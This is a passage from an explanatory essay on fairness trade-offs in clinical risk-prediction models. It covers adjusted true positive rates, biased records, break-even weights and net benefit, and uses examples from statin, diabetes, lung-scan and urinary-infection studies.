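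Hegarty, Linn and colleagues (2025) propose a way to separate these effects in *Assessing Algorithm Fairness Requires Adjustment for Risk Distribution Differences*. Their adjusted TPR estimates what a group's TPR would be if its members had the same mix of risks as a reference group. The calculation starts with each person's calibrated risk r, meaning the share of people in their group with the same score who turn out to be true cases. It then gives each person a weight w(r), the proportion of the reference group at that risk divided by the proportion of the person's own group. The adjusted TPR is

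(sum of r × w(r) over flagged people) ÷ (sum of r × w(r) over everyone in the group).

For example, suppose the threshold is 30% and each group has 1,000 people. Group A, the reference group, has 100 people at 60% risk, 100 at 40% and 800 at 5%. Group B has 50, 50 and 900 people at the same risk levels.

| Scores in group B | TPR in A | TPR in B | Raw gap (points) | Adjusted TPR in B | Adjusted gap (points) |
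|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 71% | 53% | 19 | 71% | 0 |
| People at 40% risk get a score of 25% | 71% | 32% | 40 | 43% | 29 |

If the scores are correct, the whole gap comes from the groups' different mixes of risk. If the model underestimates the risk of people in B whose true risk is 40%, it flags people at that risk in A but not in B, and an adjusted gap of 29 points remains. Hegarty and colleagues tested the measure in simulations and on a model that predicts which hospital patients will die within six months so that doctors can offer palliative care sooner.

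The adjustment requires good estimates of calibrated risk in each group, and it works only where the groups' risks overlap. In the two-group example, people in A have risks of 60%, 30% or 1.25%, and nobody in B has any of these, so B's adjusted TPR can't be calculated. The result also depends on the choice of reference group and threshold.

An adjusted gap of zero doesn't prove that a model is fair, because "equal risk" means equal given the data the developer chose to use. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that scores people only by neighbourhood and ignores their incomes and credit histories. The scores can be calibrated for both Black and white applicants even though the bank refuses loans to nearly all creditworthy Black applicants. Similarly, a hospital with poor records on one group could have a small adjusted gap and still miss most of that group's cases. A report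 should include both gaps, because the raw gap shows how many more sick people go without help and the adjusted gap helps the developer decide whether to correct the scores.

### When the records are wrong

Overall recall and the TPR gap both depend on who is recorded as a true case. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that a widely used American algorithm underestimated the health needs of Black patients, as Obermeyer discusses in *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast episode from the health policy organisation KFF. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients got lower scores. A test that counted expensive patients as the true cases would have missed the problem, because it would have used the same stand-in.

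Errors in the records can hide a real gap in TPR. In the clinic example, group B has 200 true cases and the model flags 100 of them, a TPR of 50%. Suppose the model flags 80 of the 100 who see a doctor often and 20 of the 100 who rarely do. If the records include every case in people who see a doctor often but only one in five in people who rarely do, they show 120 cases, of which the model flagged 84. Group B's recorded TPR is then 70%, the same as group A's, so a penalty on the gap would have no effect.

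Records can also overstate one group's risk, as when uneven enforcement skews arrest records. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that developers often respond by predicting arrests for violent offences, which researchers believe are less prone to this problem. Pfohl and colleagues stress that a developer can't detect such errors from the recorded data without knowing how they arose.

Methods for correcting biased labels have the same limit. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning (2019)* describes a method that gives more weight to a group's true cases when the model flags them less often than true cases overall. Since the true labels are unknown, the method has to measure that shortfall with the recorded labels.

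Blum and Stangl proved that an equal-opportunity constraint can undo some kinds of error in the records. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 200 have a 90% risk and 800 have a 10% risk. Each group has 260 true cases. The records are correct for A but miss half of B's cases at random, so B's high-risk people appear to have a 45% risk. A model that maximises accuracy on these records flags the 200 high-risk people in A and nobody in B.

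On the same faulty records, the most accurate classifier with equal TPRs flags the high-risk people in both groups. It finds 180 of A's 260 recorded cases and 90 of B's 130, which is 69% in each. The random omissions don't change B's TPR because they remove the same share of flagged and unflagged cases.

| | Accuracy, faulty records | Accuracy, true cases | Overall recall, true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
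| No constraint | 88.5% | 82% | 35% |
| Equal opportunity | 87.5% | 90% | 69% |

The constraint seems to lower accuracy by one point but actually raises it by eight, and recall doubles.

This recovery depends on strong assumptions. Both groups have the same share of high-risk people and the same two levels of risk. The errors affect only B, and they remove true cases at random, whatever the person's features. The developer also has enough data and a flexible enough model to find the best classifier. Finally, the errors can't be so severe that the apparent loss of accuracy in B outweighs the gain in A. If r is B's share of the population, η is the risk of the low-risk people, 1 − η is the risk of the high-risk people, and ν is the share of B's cases missing from the records, the condition is

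(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [2(1 − η)(1 − ν) − 1] > 0.

With equal-sized groups and η = 10%, the constraint works as long as the records miss fewer than about 89% of B's cases.

The constraint can do harm if the omissions aren't random. Suppose the records miss half the cases among B's high-risk people but none among its low-risk people. Flagging the high-risk people in both groups is still the right decision, but B's recorded TPR is 90 out of 170, or 53%, compared with 69% in A. The most accurate way to equalise the recorded rates is to stop flagging about 47 of A's high-risk people, which misses about 42 more true cases and helps nobody in B. To find out which kind of error they have, developers need to measure the outcome more accurately, for example by medical examination, in at least a random sample of people that includes some the model didn't flag.

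## When is a smaller gap worth the missed cases?

With 300 places in the two-group example, closing the gap in true positive rates finds 20 more cases in group B and 30 fewer in group A. If a detection in B counts 1.5 times as much as one in A, the gain and the loss balance, because 20 × 1.5 = 30. On outcomes alone, closing the gap is worth it only if a detection in B counts at least 1.5 times one in A. This number is the break-even weight:

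break-even weight = detections lost in the better-served group ÷ detections gained in the other group.

The break-even weight varies widely between real models. In the opioid study, reweighing detected fewer dropouts among Black patients and more among white patients, by about the same number, so the break-even weight was about 1. In the kidney study, the model with 27% recall found about 310 fewer patients overall and probably at most seven more Asian patients. Leaving aside any false alarms it avoided, that model would be worth choosing only if detecting kidney failure in one Asian patient mattered as much as detecting it in about 45 other patients.

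### How far to close the gap

A programme that gives extra weight to group B can also narrow the gap without closing it. The table shows this for the version of the example where risks vary smoothly around the threshold.

| Gap left (points) | Fewer cases found in A | More cases found in B | Break-even weight for the whole change | Weight needed for the latest swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
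| 25 | 13.8 | 11.3 | 1.22 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 23.2 | 16.8 | 1.38 | 1.94 |
| 0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 1.50 | 2.33 |

A swap is worthwhile only if the weight on detections in B exceeds the risk of the person who loses the place divided by the risk of the person who gains it. The last swap gives a place to someone at 15% risk instead of someone at 35%, so it needs a weight above 2.33. At a weight of 1.5, closing the gap completely is no better than leaving it alone, but closing half of it is better than either. A penalty weight of λ = 20 has the same effect here as a weight of 1.5 on detections in B.

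### What could justify a higher weight

Missing a case may do more harm in one group than in another. Suppose an undetected cancer kills 30% of patients in B and 20% in A, and early treatment halves both figures. A detection then saves 0.15 lives in B and 0.10 in A, so a detection in B gets a weight of 1.5 relative to one in A. To support that weight, researchers would need to follow missed patients in both groups and show that treatment works about equally well in each. A higher death rate isn't enough on its own, because if treatment prevented only a quarter of the deaths in B, a detection there would save 0.075 lives and the weight would be 0.75.

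People in B may also have fewer other ways of getting help. If doctors soon find 40% of the cases that the programme misses in A but only 10% of those it misses in B, each detection by the programme adds an average of 0.6 cases that doctors wouldn't soon have found in A and 0.9 in B, so the weight is again 1.5. Tracking people the programme didn't flag and recording when doctors diagnosed them would provide evidence for these percentages. Poor access can also lower the weight, since a flag does little for someone who can't get treatment. And if patients in B die more often because doctors diagnose them late, multiplying a weight for harm by a weight for access would count the same deaths twice.

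Past neglect is a different kind of reason because it concerns what an institution owes people rather than how much a detection helps them. To support it, the hospital's records would have to show that it served group B badly and that this caused the gap. Such a duty can't be measured as a number like 1.5, so whoever runs the programme has to choose the weight and defend it. Neglect may be a better argument for spending money on group B's records than for taking places from patients in A, who weren't responsible for it.

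A smaller gap might also build trust. If people in B learn that a screening programme misses most of their cancers, fewer may attend, and the programme will then find even fewer of those cancers. A health service could test this by changing the list at some clinics and comparing attendance there with attendance at other clinics. It would have to count attendance in A as well, since people there might lose trust when the programme finds fewer of their cases.

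How much weight to give a smaller gap is partly a value judgement, and programmes can ask the public about that part. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) asked the public about free rides to court, which can keep people from being jailed for missing a hearing. They simulated a city where 5,000 Black and 5,000 white people had court dates and Black residents lived farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. With a budget of $10,000, the most efficient plan produced 730 extra appearances and gave Black residents about 30% of the rides. An equal split produced 710 extra appearances.

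They then asked 144 Americans to make a similar choice. Only 19% chose the plan with the least incarceration overall. The equal split was the most common answer, and the average answer gave Black residents 55% of the rides. Most respondents were therefore willing to accept somewhat more incarceration in return for a different distribution of help. The question was about who gets rides in an imaginary city, so the answers can't be used to set a weight for missed cases, but a clinic could ask its own patients in the same way.

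### Counting false alarms as well

When a programme can choose how many people to flag, it also has to decide how many false alarms a detection is worth. Net benefit combines the two:

net benefit = true positives ÷ N − (false positives ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t).

N is the number of people, and t is the threshold, the risk at which flagging someone and leaving them alone are equally good. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a 5% threshold, at which leaving the disease untreated is 19 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily (95 ÷ 5). At 25%, it is three times as bad.

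At a threshold of 25%, the original list of 300 in the two-group example has a net benefit of 130 − 170 ÷ 3, or about 73 detections among the 2,000 people. The table shows the same calculation for other lists.

| | Cases found | False alarms | Net benefit in detections, t = 25% | Net benefit in detections, t = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold, 300 places | 130 | 170 | 73 | 121 |
| Levelling down | 80 | 87 | 51 | 75 |
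| Moving places from A to B | 120 | 180 | 60 | 111 |
| Minimum TPR of 80%, 500 places | 170 | 330 | 60 | 153 |
| Levelling up | 180 | 670 | −43 | 145 |

Levelling up is worse than flagging nobody if a detection is worth three false alarms, but much better than the original list if a detection is worth 19. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a paper on screening for opioid misuse, applies a standard test under which a classifier adds clinical value only if its net benefit is higher than that of both treating everyone and treating nobody.

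Net benefit counts a detection the same in every group, so it doesn't reward equality. A developer can add a preference by multiplying group B's detections by a weight. At t = 25%, the equal list is as good as the original when that weight is 1.67. Without the equal list's ten extra false alarms, it would be 1.5.

### How equal error rates can harm both groups

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues argue that equalising error rates can harm members of every group when there is no shortage of places. They estimated diabetes risk from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity, using a US health survey of 18,000 people. They assumed that a person can expect to benefit from screening if their risk is above 1.5%.

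If clinics screen everyone with a risk above 1.5%, they would reach 98.3% of white patients with diabetes and more than 99.9% of Asian patients with it. Lowering the threshold to 0.9% for white patients and raising it to 2.5% for Asian patients would make both rates 99.3%. White patients with risks between 0.9% and 1.5% would then get a test whose drawbacks probably outweigh its benefits for them, and Asian patients with risks between 1.5% and 2.5% would lose a test they could expect to benefit from. In a programme with limited places, someone else would get the test they lost, but here clinics could already screen everyone above 1.5%.

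Net benefit measures the harm. Among 1,000 Asian patients with a 2% risk, 20 have diabetes. At a threshold of 1.5%, the 980 unnecessary tests offset the benefit of about 15 detections, so not screening this group gives up a net benefit of about five detections. Among 1,000 white patients with a 1.2% risk, screening finds 12 cases, but the unnecessary tests again offset about 15, for a net loss of three. The harm per person is small because everyone affected is close to the threshold, but it isn't rare, since roughly 8% of Asian patients have risks between 1.5% and 2.5%.

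The gap in this example was under two points, favoured a minority group, and came from differences in risk rather than poor information about white patients. The argument is therefore strongest against treating any gap as proof of unfairness. It applies less to a programme that misses half the cases in one group.

### Heart disease and the guidelines for statins

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested a similar argument in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* by training penalised models. They used US insurance records for 5.8 million people aged 40 to 75 to predict who would have a heart attack, a stroke or fatal heart disease within ten years. Doctors use such predictions to decide who should take statins, which lower cholesterol. The estimated rate of these events ranged from 8.3% among Asian patients to 13.6% among Black patients.

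Pfohl and colleagues penalized gaps in both true and false positive rates between groups defined by race, ethnicity and sex, trying five penalty weights from 0.01 to 10. They calculated net benefit at risk thresholds of 7.5% and 20%, taken from treatment guidelines, and assumed that statins cut everyone's risk by 27.5%.

As the penalty's weight increased, the differences between groups' error rates shrank towards zero. At the two lowest weights, net benefit hardly changed, and the scores matched real risks slightly better. At the highest weights, net benefit fell clearly in every racial and ethnic group. The model still ranked patients almost as well, but its scores had bunched around the average, so it overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones.

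Adjusting the thresholds to correct for this recovered most of the lost net benefit but also brought back the differences in error rates. After Pfohl and colleagues made such corrections for every model, no alternative training method gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training. The alternatives included separate models for each group and training for the worst-off group.

This is strong evidence against a heavy equalized-odds penalty in this setting, but weaker evidence about penalizing the TPR gap alone, because the penalty also covered false positives. About 82% of patients started statins or had records that ended before ten years, so the researchers gave more weight to similar patients with known outcomes. They also assumed that the records were equally accurate for every group and that doctors could prescribe statins to anyone above the threshold. They write that if treatment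 places are limited, groups can lose different amounts of benefit even with the same threshold.

A smaller study shows what distorted scores would mean in a clinic. Stanford HAI's *Ensuring the Fairness of Algorithms that Predict Patient Disease Risk* (2022) describes how researchers led by Agata Foryciarz compared an unadjusted heart-risk model with two fairness adjustments. One recalibrated the scores separately for Black women, white women, Black men and white men. The other penalised differences in error rates between the four groups. The data came from 25,619 people in six long-running health studies. American guidelines recommend considering a statin when ten-year risk exceeds 7.5%, and high-intensity treatment when it exceeds 20%.

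| Model | Observed risk of people with a score of 7.5% | Observed risk of people with a score of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Equalized odds | 4.2% | 43.6% |

A doctor who followed the guidelines with the equalized-odds model would consider statins for people whose real risk was about 4%, but would not recommend high-intensity treatment to some people whose risk was above 40%. The model's AUC was 0.822, compared with 0.827 without the adjustment, so a developer who checked only how well it ranked patients would have seen almost no difference.

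Recalibration had drawbacks too. At the 7.5% threshold, it increased the standard deviation of the four groups' miss rates from 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points. At the 20% threshold, it made the scores for Black men less accurate. The test sample had only about 2,560 people, and the 43.6% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 54%.

### When benefits, records and access differ

The case for a single threshold depends on a given score meaning the same risk in every group and a flag doing the same amount of good for everyone at that risk. These assumptions often fail. If a detection is worth 1.5 times as much in B as in A, a single threshold isn't best even for someone who doesn't care about equality. In the two-group example, a detection in B would then be worth 4.5 false alarms instead of three, so the right threshold there would be 1 ÷ 5.5, or 18.2%, instead of 25%. If the programme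 could add places, it would flag the 200 people in B whose risk is 20%, and the gap would shrink from 50 points to 10.

The records may also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a second diabetes model on doctors' diagnoses instead of a definition that included blood tests. This model underestimated risk in every group, most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, so a single threshold on its scores would have screened too few patients in those three groups.

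*Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* reports that many clinical algorithms also tend to miss differences in access to healthcare, income, education and housing. Using race as a predictor doesn't always improve care. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that in 2023 a panel appointed by the American Thoracic Society decided against considering race when diagnosing lung disease, because doctors had disproportionately failed to diagnose Black patients.

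Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, adapted net benefit to include how much illness each group already has:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − base rate + e × net benefit within the group.

Here e is the share of the harm that treatment prevents. A score of 1 means nobody in the group is harmed by the disease, and a score of 0 means everyone has it and nobody gets treatment. Ordinary net benefit is zero for every group when nobody gets treatment, even though that policy does much more harm to a group with more disease.

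One study used a welfare score to compare approaches to diabetes prevention, based on records of 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. With no programme, the score per 10,000 people was 9,801 for white people and 9,380 for Asian people. A model that included ethnicity raised these to 9,808 and 9,435, so both groups gained and the worse-off group gained more. Leaving ethnicity out reduced the benefit to Asian people by 32 points. Treating a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, but it did so by making both groups worse off, which is called levelling down.

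### Lung scans when places are limited

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also studied which of 480,488 people should have a scan for lung cancer. A threshold of 1.5% selected about 4.8% of them. With that many scans available, the best threshold for the most deprived fifth was also best for the total, so there was no trade-off.

They then capped scans at 3% of people and varied the thresholds for the most deprived fifth and for everyone else. From one end of the trade-off curve to the other, the overall score changed by 0.8 points per 10,000 people, which they describe as very small, while the score of the most deprived fifth changed by 4.2, which they describe as relatively large. For comparison, screening without a cap was worth 5.0 points to the most deprived fifth.

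These numbers make the trade look better than it is, because the overall score is an average over about five times as many people. If the most deprived group made up exactly a fifth of the cohort, its gain of 4.2 would add 0.84 to the overall score. The overall score fell by 0.8, so losses among everyone else must have taken about 1.64 off it. The break-even weight for moving from one end of the curve to the other was therefore about 2. With scans for only 1% of people, it was slightly higher. A health service might well accept a weight of 2 for people in deprived areas, but it would be accepting a real loss for everyone else.

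### The calculator for urinary infections

UTICalc estimates the risk of a urinary infection in feverish children under two. If the risk is at least 2%, it recommends taking urine with a catheter, which is uncomfortable. The first version used race as a predictor and was less likely to recommend a catheter for Black children. In 2022, its developers replaced race with the child's history of urinary infections and the duration of the fever.

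Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, compared the two versions on 292 children, 112 of them Black. The new version reduced the TPR gap from 44 percentage points to 14, a clear improvement by the standard of equal opportunity. Its reported recall was about 96%, compared with 95% for the first version, so it didn't miss more infections overall. The false positive rate was about 65% in both.

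They then asked whether the children would be better off. They built a decision tree of the choices a doctor could make and the possible consequences, including an antibiotic-resistant infection, and used it to calculate expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. On a scale from 0 to 1, expected utility was 0.9504 with the first version and 0.9499 with the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference between Black and other children shrank from 0.015 to 0.007, but that change wasn't statistically significant either. Black children had the higher expected utility with both versions, the opposite of what the TPR gap would suggest.

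Many decisions changed even though the average didn't. Among Black children, the new version added 27 catheter recommendations and dropped seven. Among the other children, it added eight and dropped 35.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that fairer predictions need not lead to fairer outcomes for patients. Their results are consistent with this, but they didn't observe what happened to the children. They based the value of each outcome on medical bills. For example, a missed infection adds a second $900 visit and $4 of antibiotics, but nothing for pain or lasting damage. They also set the scale so that using a catheter and not using one had equal value in the decision tree at a risk of 2%, the calculator's existing threshold.

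A more serious problem is that the tree takes each child's risk from the version of the calculator being tested. If the first version underestimated Black children's risk, the tree would also have underestimated the harm of missing their infections. Recalibrating the scores barely changed overall expected utility, but the sample was too small to rule out a real benefit. The expected utility results therefore neither confirm nor contradict the improvement measured by equal opportunity.

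### Better data on the worse-served group

The new UTICalc narrowed the gap partly because it had more useful information. Better data can narrow a gap without reducing the total number of cases found. Suppose a new test splits the 200 people in group B with a 20% risk into 60 with a 50% risk and 140 with a risk of about 7%. With 300 places and a single threshold, the programme now finds 142 cases instead of 130. The TPR rises from 40% to 70% in B and falls from 90% to 72% in A, because some of A's places go to people in B whose estimated risk is now higher. With 360 places, A would keep its 90%.

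In *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, Reich (2021) proves that when one group has a lower base rate, its TPR can match the other group's only if the group makes up a larger share of the people selected than of the true cases, or if the model's decisions are more accurate for that group. Separate thresholds rely on the first condition. Better data, a strategy Reich calls "affirmative information", is meant to achieve the second.

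Reich tested both approaches on US survey data, predicting who would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. A true case is someone who pays, and being flagged means getting a loan. With only income, assets and debts as predictors, the model flagged a smaller share of the reliable payers with no education beyond high school than of those with more education. Reich then gave the model much more information about the less-educated group, such as food security and family structure, and let a simulated lender choose the most profitable cut-offs.

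The better data raised the less-educated group's TPR and left the other group's about the same. Separate thresholds raised the less-educated group's TPR modestly and lowered the other group's. Both groups had higher TPRs with better data than with separate thresholds, except where the lender considered bad loans relatively cheap. These results come from a simulation of lending that leaves out the cost of collecting the data. Applicants might also object to a lender asking only less-educated people whether they have enough to eat.

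Better data can lower the TPR when the threshold is low. If the threshold in the two-group example were 10%, the programme would flag all 200 people in B at 20% risk. After the new test, it would drop the 140 whose risk turned out to be 7%. This would avoid 130 false alarms but miss ten more cases, lowering B's TPR from 80% to 70%. Medical screening often uses low thresholds, as UTICalc does, so better records may not narrow a hospital's gap, even when they improve its decisions.

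Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm Design*, explain when a concern for fairness can justify a rule that increases errors in both groups to narrow the gap, though they don't argue that anyone should adopt one. Fairness can justify this only when one group has more errors than the other even under the rule that is best for it. This can happen when, for example, a hospital has less accurate data on poorer patients. Collecting better data on those patients could remove this condition, and the rule would then no longer be defensible.

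### More places and outreach

A programme that can add places can also avoid the loss, as in the two-group example with 342 places. In the lung study, scanning 4.8% of people instead of 3%, a 60% increase, removed the conflict between the most deprived fifth and everyone else. Both results are calculations that leave out the staff and scanners the extra places would need, and whether the people invited would come.

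Outreach could help people whom the model can't recognise, such as patients with few medical records. A clinic could offer screening in neighbourhoods where it has few patients, without requiring a high risk score. The Johnson County trial is evidence that contacting people can change what they do, but the county chose them by risk score, so the trial didn't test whether outreach can reach the cases a model misses.

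### How little is known about patients' outcomes

The results on heart disease, diabetes, lung cancer and urinary infections all come from running models on existing records. Net benefit and expected utility are closer to what patients care about than a TPR gap, but both are calculated using assumptions about how well treatment works. None of these studies changed the gap in a working programme and then measured whether people were healthier.

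The shortage extends to research on race and health algorithms in general. A review led by Shazia Mehmood Siddique at the University of Pennsylvania found 63 studies published between 2011 and 2023, of which 51 were modelling studies and only one was a randomised trial. Some algorithms reduced racial disparities, while others left them unchanged or made them worse.

The review also shows why it matters to measure patient outcomes. American hospitals quickly adopted a kidney-function formula without race to reduce inequity. According to Medical Xpress (2024), the reviewers found that the change also appeared to reduce access to chemotherapy and make fewer Black patients eligible for clinical trials. Testing how well the formula detects kidney disease would not have revealed either effect, because doctors also use it for those other decisions.

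A programme with limited places could gather some of the missing evidence itself. In the two-group example, the original list and the equal list differ only in 100 people from A and 100 from B. The programme could hold a lottery within each of these two sets, give half the people places, and then compare the outcomes of winners and losers. The results would show how much a place helps in each group, which the programme needs to know to choose a weight. With only about 50 true cases among the 200 people, it would probably have to repeat the lottery for several years or combine its results with those of other programmes.
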